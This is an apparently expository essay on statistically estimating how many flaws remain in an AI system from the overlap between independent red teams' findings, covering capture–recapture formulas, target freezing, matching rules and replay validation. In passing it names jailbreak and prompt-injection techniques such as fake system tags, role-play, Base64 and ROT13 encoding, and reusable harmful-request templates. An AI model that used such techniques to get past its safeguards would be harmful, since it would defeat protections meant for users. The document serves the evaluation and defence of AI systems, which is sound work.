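# Designing multi-team AI red-team exercises so that overlap between findings can be interpreted

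## What overlap between red teams can show

AI red-teaming is the practice of trying to make an AI system fail or cause harm, to find its weaknesses before someone exploits them. One red team might try to talk a chatbot into giving dangerous instructions, while another might hide a command in a web page that an AI agent will later read. *Red Teaming in the Public Interest* (2025) traces how AI developers took the practice from the military and cybersecurity. Red teams have traditionally described what went wrong and how they caused it. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) note in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that red teams increasingly report numbers, often the attack success rate, which is the fraction of attacks that a judge marks as successful.

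An attack success rate describes only the attacks that were tried. It does not show how many weaknesses remain undiscovered, which is often what the person deciding on a release most wants to know. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) describes the main aim of red-teaming as coverage, meaning a complete view of the ways in which a system can do harm. One team's list of findings, however long, does not show how close the team came to full coverage.

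If two teams search the same system separately and find mostly the same weaknesses, there are probably few others that they could find. If their lists hardly overlap, there may be many more. With some care, an organiser can use the overlap to estimate how many weaknesses remain undiscovered.

Here, the target is the exact combination of model version, system prompt, filters, tools and settings under test. A flaw is one distinct weakness of the target, which many different prompts may expose. A finding is one team's report of a suspected flaw, before anyone has validated it or matched it with other reports. The overlap is the set of flaws that more than one team found.

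### From wildlife counts to software inspection

The statistical method, called capture–recapture, comes from ecology. To estimate how many frogs live in a pond, biologists catch some, mark them, release them and later make a second catch. The share of marked frogs in the second catch indicates what share of the population was in the first. The simplest formula is named after the ornithologist Frederick Lincoln and the fisheries biologist C. G. J. Petersen. It multiplies the sizes of the two catches and divides by the number of marked frogs in the second. In *The New Era of AI Vulnerability Discovery*, Aggarwal and Singh give an example with 41 frogs in the first catch and 62 in the second, 6 of them marked, which puts the population at 41 × 62 / 6, or about 424.

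Software engineers began using the method in the early 1970s. Briand, El-Emam and colleagues (2001), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content*, credit the first use to Harlan Mills, who proposed in 1972 to plant artificial defects in a program before testing it. The planted defects correspond to the marked frogs. If the testers find half of them, they have presumably found about half of the real ones too. Critics later objected that planted defects are much easier to find than natural ones. In 1973 Basin used two testers instead of planted defects and treated whatever the first tester found as marked.

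The version closest to red-teaming dates from 1992, when Stephen Eick and colleagues applied capture–recapture to software inspection, in which several people read the same document and list its defects. The inspectors searched alone before they met, so each list could count as a separate catch. Eick's group tried this on 13 reviews of software requirements and designs. Nobody knew how many defects the documents contained, so the best available check was to ask the inspectors, who thought the estimates seemed plausible.

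Briand and colleagues could check their estimates against a better standard. They used requirements documents, each with between 15 and 29 known defects, that professionals at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center had inspected in two experiments. They computed estimates for many combinations of inspectors. The estimates tended to be too low, and with fewer than four inspectors they were rather inaccurate. Ahrefors, Thelin and colleagues (2004), in *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research*, found that most of the work in the field had gone into evaluating estimators, and called for more experience of applying them. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Effective Automated Decision Support for Managing Crowdtesting*, later applied capture–recapture to 218 projects in which crowds of online workers tested software. They predicted the total number of bugs with a median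 error below 3% in the second half of a project, but that total seems to include only the bugs the crowd had reported by the end, not those the whole crowd missed.

### The two-team estimate

If team A finds 40 flaws in a target, team B finds 30, and 12 are on both lists, the teams have found 40 + 30 − 12 = 58 distinct flaws.

| | Team B found it | Team B missed it |
|---|---|---|
| **Team A found it** | 12 | 28 |
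| **Team A missed it** | 18 | unknown |

Team B's 30 flaws can serve as a test of team A, which found 12 of them, or 40%. If team A was, on average, as likely to find team B's flaws as any others, then it found about 40% of all the flaws. Team A found 40 flaws, so the total would be about 100. Starting from team A's flaws gives the same total, because team B found 12 of those 40, or 30%, and its 30 flaws are 30% of 100.

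In symbols, let N be the total number of flaws, n₁ and n₂ the numbers that the two teams found, and m the number that both found. If team A finds each flaw with probability p₁ and team B, independently, with probability p₂, then on average n₁ is N·p₁, n₂ is N·p₂ and m is N·p₁·p₂. Multiply the first two, divide by the third, and both probabilities cancel. What remains is the Lincoln–Petersen estimate:

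N ≈ n₁ · n₂ / m

The method is attractive because the teams' detection rates cancel out, so nobody has to know them beforehand. In the example, the estimated total is 40 × 30 / 12 = 100 flaws, including 42 that neither team found (the empty cell of the table).

The formula behaves badly when m is small. It runs too high on average, and when the teams have no flaw in common it asks for a division by zero. Douglas Chapman proposed a correction in 1951 that adds one to each count:

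N ≈ (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1) / (m + 1) − 1

For the example this is 41 × 31 / 13 − 1, or about 97, so around 39 flaws remain unfound. The usual formula for the variance of Chapman's estimate, which statisticians take from George Seber's textbook on animal abundance, is:

Variance ≈ (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1)(n₁ − m)(n₂ − m) / [(m + 1)² (m + 2)]

In the example, the variance is 41 × 31 × 28 × 18 / (13² × 14), or about 271, and its square root, the standard error, is about 16.5. A rough 95% interval, two standard errors either way, runs from about 64 to 130 flaws in total. Since 58 are already known, about 6 to 72 remain to be found. With only 12 shared flaws, the estimate cannot be more precise than this.

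Even that interval accounts only for chance. In *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, Theodoro (2026) tested capture–recapture on AI agents' actions recorded in several incomplete logs. A separate ledger, which the estimator never saw, held the true count. Under favourable conditions, with two well-chosen records, a simple 95% interval of this kind around Chapman's estimate covered the true count in 250 of 277 runs (90%).

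### What has to be true

The estimate depends on four assumptions. The set of flaws must stay the same while the teams search. Whoever compares the lists must match findings correctly. The teams must work independently. At least one team must be equally likely to find every flaw. Each assumption can fail in ways that bias the estimate in a known direction.

| Assumption | How it fails | Estimate moves | Design step |
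|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged population | The developer patches team A's flaws before team B has searched | Up | Freeze the target |
| Correct matching | Two reports of one flaw pass as two flaws | Up | Written matching rule |
| Correct matching | Two different flaws pass as one | Down | Written matching rule |
| Correct matching | A false finding stays on one list | Up | Validation of every finding |
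| Independent teams | Team B follows team A's leads | Down | Blinding (keeping each team unaware of the other's attempts and results) |
| Independent teams | Each team keeps to its own territory | Up | Assignment of methods and areas |
| Equal findability for at least one team | The same flaws are easy for both teams | Down | Separate analysis of strata (defined parts of the search space); checks with planted flaws |

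Repairing flaws as reports come in is sensible, but it distorts the estimate of how many flaws the target has. If the target has 100 flaws, team A might find 40, and the developer might patch 10 of those before team B starts. Team B then finds 30% of the remaining 90, which is 27 flaws, of which 9 are on team A's list. The Lincoln–Petersen estimate is 40 × 27 / 9 = 120, which is too high. If the developer instead patches nothing but releases an update that adds 20 flaws, team B finds 36, of which 12 are on team A's list, and the estimate is again 120. That is correct for the updated target but not for the one team A tested.

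Matching deserves more attention than it usually gets, because m is the smallest of the three numbers and the estimate divides by it. In the example, Chapman's estimate is 97 with 12 matches, but it would be 90 with 13, 105 with 11 and 126 with 9. A reviewer who is slightly too strict or too lenient in matching findings can therefore change the estimate by the standard error or more.

False findings inflate the estimate in a similar way, because they lengthen one team's list and the other team hardly ever reports the same mistake. If 6 of team A's 40 findings turned out not to be flaws, the estimate would drop from 97 to about 82. Ecologists know the problem from genetic surveys, in which a misread sample creates a "ghost" animal that nobody ever catches again. Takamatsu, Murakami and colleagues (2026) measured the effect on a large body of computer code in *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused"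 in a Lean Formalization*. They compared a complete list of the links between the code's parts with the output of a text search, 81.8% of which was correct. The resulting estimate was 1.22 times the true number, very nearly 1 divided by 0.818.

*Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (2026) gives some idea of how common one-off findings are. The security company Snyk had AI models review the same small JavaScript applications five times. Of the 161 findings that matched nothing on the reference list from Snyk's own scanner, 80 turned up in only one of the five runs. A one-off may be a real flaw that is hard to find, or it may be a mistake. The formula treats both alike, so somebody has to tell them apart before using it.

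Dependence between teams can raise or lower the overlap between their findings. Briand and colleagues point out that inspectors who collaborate find more defects in common, while inspectors who specialise find fewer. Similarly, a team that knows the other team's results will raise the overlap if it builds on them, but lower it if it is paid only for new discoveries and so steers away from them.

When two sources tend to miss the same things, an estimate based on their overlap can be far too low. In Theodoro's experiment, two of the telemetry logs travelled through relay programs that the test shut down at the same moment, so both logs tended to lose the same actions. The 95% interval estimated from those two logs alone contained the true count in 10 of 277 runs (technical faults had removed another 23 planned runs). The estimate was too low by 54 actions on average, and nothing in the output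 indicated the error. Theodoro's main estimator also used a different kind of record, the state in which the agents had left their environment, and its interval contained the true count in 269 of the same 277 runs. Red teams differ from telemetry logs, but two teams that learned from the same collection of published jailbreaks may have a similar problem, because they may tend to miss the same vulnerabilities.

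The last assumption is the least intuitive. Some flaws are easier than others for practically any team to find. A flaw's detection probability is the chance that a given team finds it within its allotted effort. If a target has 50 easy flaws, each with a detection probability of 0.6 for every team, and 50 hard ones, each with a probability of 0.1, two teams working independently will each find about 35 flaws. About 18.5 of these will be found by both teams, nearly all of them easy. The Lincoln–Petersen estimate of the total is then 35 × 35 / 18.5, or about 66, which is about a third below the true total of 100 even though the teams didn't communicate. The overlap on easy flaws makes the teams look more thorough than they are. This is probably partly why Briand's estimates were low.

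If team B instead finds every flaw, easy or hard, with probability 0.35, it still finds 35 but shares only about 12.25 with team A. The estimate is then 35 × 35 / 12.25 = 100, which is the correct total. Only one team needs to be equally likely to find every flaw, however much the other team's chances vary from flaw to flaw. No real red team meets this condition perfectly, but an organiser may be able to get one reasonably close, for instance by having it draw its test cases at random.

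### Why a small overlap is hard to read

Suppose the two teams had again found 40 and 30 flaws but shared only 3. The Lincoln–Petersen estimate rises to 400. Chapman's rises to 317, with a standard error of about 126, so with this few matches even the choice of formula matters. These numbers alone don't show that the target has many flaws, because at least three different situations would produce them.

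If the teams have only 3 findings in common, the target may have about 400 flaws, of which team A found 40 and team B found 30. Or it may have 100, split evenly between two areas such as chat and tool use. If team A found 36 flaws in chat and 4 in tool use, while team B found 1 in chat and 29 in tool use, they would share about 3 by chance. Or the teams may have 12 flaws in common, as in the original example, but have described them differently, so a reviewer recognised only 3 of the matches. The total is then still about 97, and the reviewer would count 67 distinct flaws when there are 58.

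These explanations produce identical counts, so telling them apart requires logs that show where each team spent its effort and a second review of the matches by someone working from a written rule. An organiser has to arrange both before the teams start. A large overlap needs the same scrutiny, since it may mean that few flaws remain or only that both teams worked through the same list of tricks.

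Overlap also cannot reveal flaws that neither team could have found with the access, languages and methods it had. Such flaws contribute nothing to n₁, n₂ or m, so the estimate leaves them out. Two teams that test only in English through a chat window will not find failures that occur only in Thai, or only when the model reads a poisoned file. In *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0*, 134 of the 158 findings that matched Snyk's reference list recurred in all five runs. Anyone who treated two such runs as two teams would see a large overlap and infer that little was left. Yet one of the reviewers, Claude Opus 4.6 at a medium setting, found none of the listed flaws in cross-site request forgery (tricking a logged-in user's browser into sending a request) or insecure transport, and more runs would have missed them too. The 97 in the example is therefore an estimate of the flaws these two teams could have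 found, and an organiser who reports it should also state the access, languages and methods they had.

### What past exercises have published

To estimate how much overlap to expect, an organiser needs results from an earlier exercise that show which teams found each flaw. A brief search found no such results for any AI red-team exercise, though they may exist.

The closest candidate is an exercise held in October 2024 at CAMLIS, a conference on machine learning in information security. Kennedy and colleagues describe how the organisers picked red teamers from the 30 best scorers in an earlier online round and split them into two teams, which attacked systems from four model owners. Their paper gives no counts by team or by flaw. The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps* reports that participants found 139 new ways to break the systems and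 that the results were never published. A participant's blog post, *unofficial publication* (2025), apparently about the same exercise, also mentions a report that never appeared.

A total like 139 is not enough to estimate how many flaws remain hidden. Suppose it referred to the distinct flaws found by two teams that had searched the same target. If each team had found 80, they would have shared 21, and the Lincoln–Petersen estimate would be about 305 flaws in total, with about 166 still hidden. If each had found 120, they would have shared 101, and the estimate would be about 143, with about 4 still hidden.

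The big public competitions publish larger numbers, but they count attempts or successful attacks rather than distinct flaws. NIST's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports more than 250,000 attempts by over 400 participants against 13 models, with at least one success against every model. Gray Swan (2025), a company that runs such contests, counted 62,000 successful breaks in a challenge covering 22 models and 44 harmful behaviours. That is an average of 64 breaks for each pairing of a model with a behaviour, so a great many of them must be repeat discoveries of the same flaw. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge*, a 2024 exercise with experts from nine Asian countries, likewise reports more than 1,000 successful prompts. To measure overlap, someone would have to sort the breaks or prompts into distinct flaws and record who found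 each.

Capture–recapture has begun to appear in related work. Theodoro cites a 2026 preprint by Daishiro Hirashima that uses it to estimate how complete an AI model's security audit of a web application is. The model there is the searcher rather than the target. Another project on Theodoro's list used the method to count labelling errors found by AI judges, but its intervals, though valid, were too wide to be more useful than a plain count.

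## Fixing the target and deciding when two findings are the same flaw

Before any team starts, the organiser has to settle exactly which system the teams will attack and how to decide whether two reports describe the same flaw. Both questions are much harder to settle once reports are coming in, as the organisers of Generative Red Team 2 found at the DEF CON hacking conference in August 2024.

*To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) describes a two-day exercise in which 495 participants attacked OLMo, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI, and filed 200 flaw reports. A second model, WildGuard, screened the conversation for harmful content. While working through the reports, the judging panel discovered that this filter was more permissive than expected. When WildGuard detected a harmful request, it sent the request back to OLMo with added instructions to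 refuse, rather than blocking the reply, so OLMo could still comply. Participants didn't know this, and many of their reports reflected it.

The panel also changed its acceptance criteria on the first day. It wanted evidence of systematic failure, but many participants sent single prompts that had worked, so it added a $50 bounty for interesting single prompts alongside the $500 bounty for systematic flaws. By the end of the day participants were mass-producing jailbreaks (prompts that disguise their purpose to get past safeguards), and the panel excluded these from the smaller bounty. The organisers were also changing the documentation, and at this event a flaw meant behaviour that contradicted it. After one participant showed that OLMo readily gave legal advice, some of it wrong, the organisers listed legal advice as an unsupported use.

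These decisions were reasonable for an event not designed to measure overlap, but they would have invalidated an overlap estimate. Legal advice stopped counting as a flaw halfway through the event. If one team had submitted a single-prompt jailbreak on the first day and another had submitted the same one on the second, only the first would have counted, and the organiser would have missed a match.

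### Freezing the target

The target includes everything that can affect whether an attack works or whether the result counts as a flaw: the model's weights, the system prompt, the filters and their thresholds, the tools and the data they return, the sampling settings, and the written policy that defines bad behaviour. The organiser should record all of these and keep them unchanged until the last team has finished.

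A model's name does not identify its weights. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, tested models served by a hosting company and meant to exclude any that had helped to generate the attacks. One got through because the company served a compressed version under a slightly different name. They now plan to compare checkpoints (saved sets of weights) instead of names. They also lost two of their ten chosen systems when the company changed its offering shortly after they picked them. An organiser who depends on a hosted model should get a commitment that the version will stay available, or arrange a private copy.

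Sampling settings affect some models much more than others. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* summarises a project by AI safety bodies from eight countries and the European Commission. One of two models became less accurate at cybersecurity tasks as testers raised its temperature, the setting that controls how random its output is, while the other barely changed. Seah, Zheng and colleagues' *International Joint Testing Exercise* (2026) reports that, in another part of the project, Korean testers saw no significant effect of temperature on a different model's safety. An organiser can't know beforehand how much temperature will affect the target, but fixing it at the value real users will get takes no extra effort.

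Organizers need to test the tools before the freeze. In the cybersecurity tests that UK AISI describes, the models ran into bugs in their virtual machines on 13–40% of the tasks they failed. Teams can't find flaws that depend on a broken tool, and if it is repaired halfway through, only those who search afterwards can find them. Sending a few known harmful requests before Generative Red Team 2 began might likewise have revealed the filter setting. Rerunning the same requests every morning is an easy way to notice that something has changed.

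When the target is an agent with memory, attacks can change it. Irarrázaval (2026), in *What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant*, invited the public to email an AI assistant and make it leak a secret file. After about 500 emails, the assistant had recorded in its memory that it was probably part of a security exercise. Obvious attacks early in a batch also made it more suspicious of later emails, so Irarrázaval began giving each email a fresh context. Two red teams sharing such an agent would interfere with each other even if they never communicated. Each team should have its own copy, and the organiser should restore the same saved state before every session. The memory can work normally within a session, so teams can still test attacks that take several turns.

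A developer can easily freeze an unreleased model by setting one copy aside for the exercise and continuing to improve another. Freezing a live product is riskier, because every flaw the teams report stays open to real attackers until the exercise ends.

### When a fix cannot wait

The simplest solution is to repair the live product and leave the teams' copy unchanged. If there is no separate copy, the organiser can still get a usable estimate by counting only flaws that were present when each team tested.

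In the earlier example, patching 10 of team A's 40 flaws before team B searched raised the estimate from 100 to 120. Without those 10, team A's list has 30 flaws, and 9 of the 27 that team B found are on it. The estimate is then 30 × 27 / 9 = 90, which is the number of flaws team B could have found. Adding back the 10 patched flaws gives 100.

An update that introduces flaws needs the opposite correction, which is to remove team B's findings that do not work on the old version. In the other example, where an update added 20 flaws, these make up on average 6 of team B's 36 findings. Removing them gives an estimate of 40 × 30 / 12 = 100, the correct total for the version that team A attacked.

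Both corrections require the organiser to keep the old version, at least for replays, and to run every finding on both versions. One patch often stops several attacks, so striking out only the flaw that the developer meant to fix isn't enough. A broad repair such as a retrained filter probably also closes flaws that nobody had found. After such a repair, the organiser can estimate how many flaws the two versions share, but can't recover the original total by adding back the known repairs. If most of team A's findings stop working, it is better to treat the repaired system as a new target and start again.

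### What counts as one flaw

Suppose two teams attack a bank's customer-service agent and file 11 reports, all worded differently. The developer later works out why each attack succeeded.

| Report | Technique | Harm | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Fake system message | Leaks customer data | Users can insert system tags |
| A2 | Fake system message | Leaks customer data | Users can insert system tags |
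| A3 | Fake system message | Makes a payment | Users can insert system tags |
| A4 | Role-play | Writes a phishing email | Nothing blocks phishing emails |
| A5 | Encoding (Base64) | Leaks customer data | Filter reads only plain text |
| A6 | Encoding (Base64) | Writes a phishing email | Nothing blocks phishing emails |
| B1 | Fake system message | Makes a payment | Users can insert system tags |
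| B2 | Fake system message | Writes a phishing email | Nothing blocks phishing emails |
| B3 | Role-play | Writes a phishing email | Nothing blocks phishing emails |
| B4 | Role-play | Leaks customer data | Model drops privacy rules in fiction |
| B5 | Encoding (ROT13) | Leaks customer data | Filter reads only plain text |

The organiser could count prompts, techniques, combinations of technique and harm, or causes. With Chapman's correction, the same 11 reports give these estimates:

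| Unit of counting | Team A | Team B | Both | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 6 | 5 | 0 | 41 |
| Technique and harm | 5 | 5 | 3 | 8 |
| Cause | 3 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Technique | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

An estimate from lists this short is unreliable, but the choice of unit matters just as much for long lists. An organiser who chose the unit after seeing the reports could get almost any estimate.

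Counting prompts is the easiest method to rule out, since two teams will almost never write the same text. Software testers have measured the error from this kind of counting in fuzzing, where a program feeds another program huge numbers of odd inputs and saves those that make it crash. *Evaluating Fuzz Testing* (2018) describes an experiment with 57,142 crashing inputs for one small program, cxxfilt. The researchers ran every input on 812 later versions of the program to see which change stopped each crash, and traced nearly all the inputs to 9 bugs. A popular fuzzer's rule, which compares the paths inputs take through the code, would have counted 57,044 "unique" crashes.

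The researchers also tried stack hashing, a rule that compares the last few functions the program entered before the crash. It counted 595 bugs instead of 9, yet about 16% of its groups mixed crashes from different bugs. One of the 9 bugs had no group of its own and could have disappeared from the count. A matching rule can thus split some flaws and merge others at the same time, so a plausible total does not show that the rule works.

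A stricter rule for grouping crashes by call history still does not give an accurate bug count. *The Art, Science, and Engineering of Fuzzing* (2018) explains that a coarse rule, which uses only function names, tends to group unrelated crashes, while a finer one also uses line numbers and more of the call history. According to the survey, there was no known direct test of the assumption that similar crashes come from similar bugs. *FirmReBugger* (2026), a benchmark for fuzzers of device software, describes such rules as inaccurate, usually because they count too many bugs.

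The cxxfilt researchers grouped inputs by cause, and counted two as exposing the same bug if the same minimal fix stopped both. This standard is appealing because the developer has to repair causes. It works well for flaws in the ordinary software around a model, such as the system tags in the example. But a language model has no line of code inside it to correct, and retraining it may stop a hundred unrelated attacks at once, which would then all count as the same flaw. Even for cxxfilt, the researchers had to split one large update by hand into five separate fixes. Diagnosis also takes the developer's time, and often comes long after the exercise.

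Techniques are easier to recognise, but there are too few of them. *AutoPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) tested an automated red team for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads. On one open model, the red team found a successful attack for more than 90% of the 34 techniques on its list. Two teams this thorough would agree on nearly every technique, and the estimate of what remained to be found would be close to zero, even if each technique also worked for many harms that neither team had tried.

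For most exercises, the combination of technique and harm is the best compromise. Matchers can usually apply it to a report without waiting for a diagnosis, and it stays close to what a release decision depends on. *ASPIRE* (2026), another automated red team for agents, uses a similar unit made up of consequence, method and environment. According to Damianakis and Psounis, a version of ASPIRE's search that kept reusing what had worked succeeded in 45.5% of its attacks but found only 24 unique vulnerabilities, while a version that kept exploring succeeded in 40.0% and found 81. They also report that three defences removed between 7.3% and 18.8% of ASPIRE's vulnerabilities but none reduced the number of working methods, so counting only techniques would have missed the improvement.

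The drawback is that one attack idea can count many times. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), the paper on Gray Swan's 2025 competition, describes a template into which an attacker could insert almost any harmful request. It worked against Gemini 1.5 Flash on 58% of the tested behaviours, which would be about 25 of the competition's 44. If two teams found this template, they might gain 25 matches at once, but if only one did, they would gain none. The formula treats the 25 as separate discoveries, so it overstates how certain the estimate is.

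When a team finds a technique that works, it can try it on every harm on the list before filing its reports. A script can do most of this. In the example, both teams knew the fake system message technique but had tried it on different sets of harms, so their findings matched on only one harm. The organiser can also record technique and harm in separate fields and report the overlap in techniques next to the main result.

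### Recognising the same technique

This unit only works if people agree on which technique an attack uses. Damianakis and Psounis point out that the field has no shared standard for what counts as a different technique, so an organiser has to choose one and write it down.

MLCommons, the consortium behind the jailbreak benchmark, sorts attacks by mechanism, meaning how they get past a model's safeguards. Maple and colleagues describe a hierarchy of four families, eight categories and 17 mechanisms. Each attack gets only its dominant mechanism, and a separate list covers the harms. That separation suits an overlap exercise because crossing the 17 mechanisms with the benchmark's 11 harms gives 187 possible combinations. But MLCommons was sorting well-documented attacks that it had picked itself. Red teams' reports are messier, and matchers may disagree about which mechanism dominates.

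Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *SoK*, labelled attack templates from 13 public collections and found that the median template combined three techniques. Their taxonomy, PIAtlas, gives an attack every label that fits. Annotators decode any hidden text first, then check for the other types in a fixed order, with written rules for close calls. An AI model assigned the labels. To test them, one author labelled 300 attacks without seeing the model's answers or where the attacks came from. Agreement between the two sets of labels was 0.92 for techniques and 0.97 for the six broader classes, where 1 means identical labels. Matchers who did not help to write the rules would probably agree less.

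If two teams' attacks share two techniques out of three, neither the dominant technique nor the full set of labels clearly shows whether they exploit the same flaw. A more practical test is to remove one element at a time and replay the attack. Elements the attack works without should not count in the comparison. In the bank example nothing blocks phishing emails, so the role-play, the encoding and the fake system message in A4, A6, B2 and B3 were unnecessary, and the four reports describe one flaw. Each team then has four flaws, three of them shared, and the estimate drops from 8 to about 5, close to the 4 that came from counting causes. The replays take some computing time, but the developer doesn't have to do a full diagnosis.

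Software can compare the wording of attacks instead. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* used embeddings, lists of numbers that place similar texts close together, and linked attacks on different behaviours when their similarity was above 0.9 (1 means the embeddings point in the same direction). This worked well for finding templates that attackers reused. In a separate analysis of attacks on one behaviour, the clusters roughly matched attack strategies.

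Red teams, however, write in different styles, and the exercise needs to match findings between teams. Damianakis and Psounis tested a similar problem by clustering attacks from different benchmarks. Within one benchmark, pairs of attacks with the same set of techniques landed in the same cluster 98% of the time. Across benchmarks, such pairs did so only 0.3% of the time, compared with 15% for random pairs. If teams differ in style as much as benchmarks do, comparing embeddings will find the duplicates within each team's list but miss nearly all the overlap between teams.

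Reworded versions of the same attack can also be mistaken for different attacks. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection thousands* (Zorz, 2026) describes PIPETTE, a system from researchers at three universities that sorts successful attacks by technique and rewards its attacker for finding new ones. The researchers compared two older attack tools, which had produced 7,132 and 4,282 working attacks on the same model. They retrained the model on each collection and then attacked it with methods it had not seen. The version trained on the larger collection did worse, with up to 19 of 40 tasks hijacked, against 11 for the other. The test was small, but the same pattern appeared in three of the four setups. Both tools had built-in checks for variety, but one had satisfied its check by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text.

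### Matching the reports

The running example's estimate of 97 flaws rests on 12 matches. If the matchers had recognised only 8, the estimate would be about 140, with 78 flaws still unfound. If they had recognised 16, it would be about 74, with 20 unfound. A difference of four matches in either direction could plausibly change a decision about release, so matching needs a proper procedure.

Deciding whether two findings are the same flaw starts with a written rule. One workable rule is that they are the same if they cause the same harm, reach the model by the same route (a chat window or a poisoned file, for example) and need the same technique. People can still disagree about how to apply a rule this short, so it needs borderline examples. The rulings below on authority and role-play follow PIAtlas.

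| Borderline pair | Ruling | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The same trick in different words | Same flaw | Rewording does not expose a new weakness |
| Base64 and ROT13 encoding | Same flaw | Both hide the request from a filter that reads only plain text |
| Authority claimed through a fake system tag, or in ordinary prose | Different flaws | One imitates a trusted format, while the other gives the model a reason to comply |
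| The model plays a doctor, or the user claims to be one | Different flaws | One changes the model's role, while the other makes a claim about a real person |
| A leak of one customer's name, or of the whole record | Same flaw | The harm is the same, and severity goes in a separate field |

The matchers should try the rule on old reports, perhaps 50 from an earlier exercise or from the developer's own files. Each disagreement gives them another borderline example. The panel at Generative Red Team 2 learned during the event that it needed different standards for single prompts and systematic flaws, which it would probably have discovered a few weeks earlier in a trial. Seah and colleagues also recommend settling ambiguous cases before testing starts. In their exercise, annotators sometimes reached different verdicts on the same record of an agent's actions. One open question was whether it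 was acceptable to send personal data to a doctor without anonymising it. After the trial, the organiser freezes the rule along with the target.

Two people then match the reports separately, without knowing which team wrote each one. A matcher who works for the developer may prefer a large overlap because it makes the target look safer, and anyone may hesitate to merge reports from teams that are supposed to be different. The organiser can put all reports into one template, remove names and other identifying details, and shuffle them into a single pile. The matchers sort this pile into flaws, applying the same standard to duplicates within a team and matches between teams. Comparing 40 findings with 30 takes 1,200 comparisons, but sorting them by harm first cuts this to about 200 if they are spread evenly over six harms.

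The usual measure of agreement, the percentage of all pairs on which the matchers agree, can hide serious disagreement because almost all the pairs are obviously unrelated. Suppose each matcher marks 12 of the 1,200 pairs as the same flaw, but they have only 8 of these in common. They agree on 1,192 pairs, or 99.3%, but on only half of the 16 pairs that at least one of them marked. Accepting only the 8 common pairs gives an estimated total of about 140 flaws, while accepting all 16 gives about 74. The organiser should therefore publish the agreement on possible matches, here 8 of 16, instead of the 99.3%.

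People can also agree on a final verdict but disagree about the reasons for it. Maple and colleagues had nine people judge whether 40 model responses broke the rules. Reliability was 0.88 for the final verdict, but only 0.54 and 0.63 for the two judgments behind it (respectively, whether the response treated the harmful act as acceptable and whether it helped someone carry it out). Two matchers may similarly agree that an attack is serious but disagree about its technique, so the organiser should measure agreement on harm and technique separately.

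A third person, also unaware of who wrote the reports, then decides the disputed pairs and writes down why. In the example that means 8 decisions, perhaps an afternoon's work. The organiser should still keep the strict and the lenient counts, since they show how much of the result depends on this one person. Full logs of the attempts also let the organiser match the findings again later under a different rule.

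AI models could do some of this work more cheaply, but the evidence from related tasks is discouraging. Seah and colleagues compared two AI judges with human annotators on whether an agent had behaved safely. Depending on the language, one judge disagreed with the humans on 15–36% of the tasks and the other on 23–41%. The judges were usually more lenient than the humans, but both were stricter in Mandarin. Deciding whether two reports match is a different task, and newer models may do better. An organiser who wants to use one should therefore test it on the old reports first. The human matchers should not see its answers until they have finished, so that the answers don't influence them. The joint exercise kept the judges' verdicts on a separate sheet for this reason, after feedback from an earlier round.

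### Validating each flaw once

Many attacks work only some of the time because a language model's output is partly random. Organisers can replay each finding and accept it only if it succeeds often enough. They should do this after matching, so that each flaw gets a single verdict.

Suppose a finding must succeed in at least 3 of 10 replays. A flaw that works 20% of the time passes this test about 32% of the time. If both teams found it and the organiser tests their reports separately, both reports pass only about 10% of the time. About 44% of the time exactly one passes, so it looks as if only one team found the flaw.

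Suppose that half of a target's 100 flaws always work, the other half work 20% of the time, and the teams find both kinds equally often. A single test of each flaw would accept about 66 of the 100. If the organiser matches the findings before testing them, team A keeps 26.4 of its 40 flaws on average, team B keeps 19.8 of its 30, and 7.9 of the 12 shared flaws survive. The estimate is then 66, which is correct. If the organiser instead tests each team's findings separately, the two lists are just as long on average but share only 6.6 flaws, and the estimate rises to 79, which is neither the number of flaws that meet the standard nor the number that exist.

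Every flaw should get the same total number of replays, divided between the teams' prompts if two teams found it. If the organiser instead replays each team's prompt 10 times and accepts the flaw when either prompt passes, a flaw that works 20% of the time is accepted 54% of the time when two teams found it, compared with 32% when only one did. Too many shared flaws are then accepted, which makes the estimate too low.

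Setting the threshold means deciding which flaws matter. The table shows the chance that a flaw passes, given how often it actually works.

| Test | Works 10% of the time | 20% | 30% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 10 replays | 65% | 89% | 97% | 99.9% |
| 3 of 10 replays | 7% | 32% | 62% | 95% |
| 9 of 30 replays | 0.2% | 13% | 57% | 99% |

Using 30 replays instead of 10 separates unreliable flaws from dependable ones more clearly, but triples the testing. A flaw that works only one time in ten can still be serious, because an attacker may keep trying. The organiser might therefore accept a single confirmed success for the worst harms and require three successes in ten replays for other harms. The estimate depends on the organiser setting these thresholds before the exercise and applying them equally to every team.

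Someone also has to judge whether each replay succeeded. For the example's 58 distinct flaws, 10 replays each mean 580 responses to read, which makes an AI judge attractive. The judge that Maple and colleagues used flagged 37.9% of safe responses as unsafe, partly because they had tuned it to avoid missing unsafe ones. If a judge wrongly flagged safe responses at that rate, independently on each replay, a finding that never worked would still pass the 3-in-10 test about 80% of the time. A person should therefore check the successes that the judge reports, at least until enough are confirmed for the finding to pass.

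## Keeping the teams unaware of each other's results

When two teams report the same flaw, the match is evidence about how many flaws remain only if each team found it independently. If team B heard about the flaw from team A, the match shows only that information passed between them.

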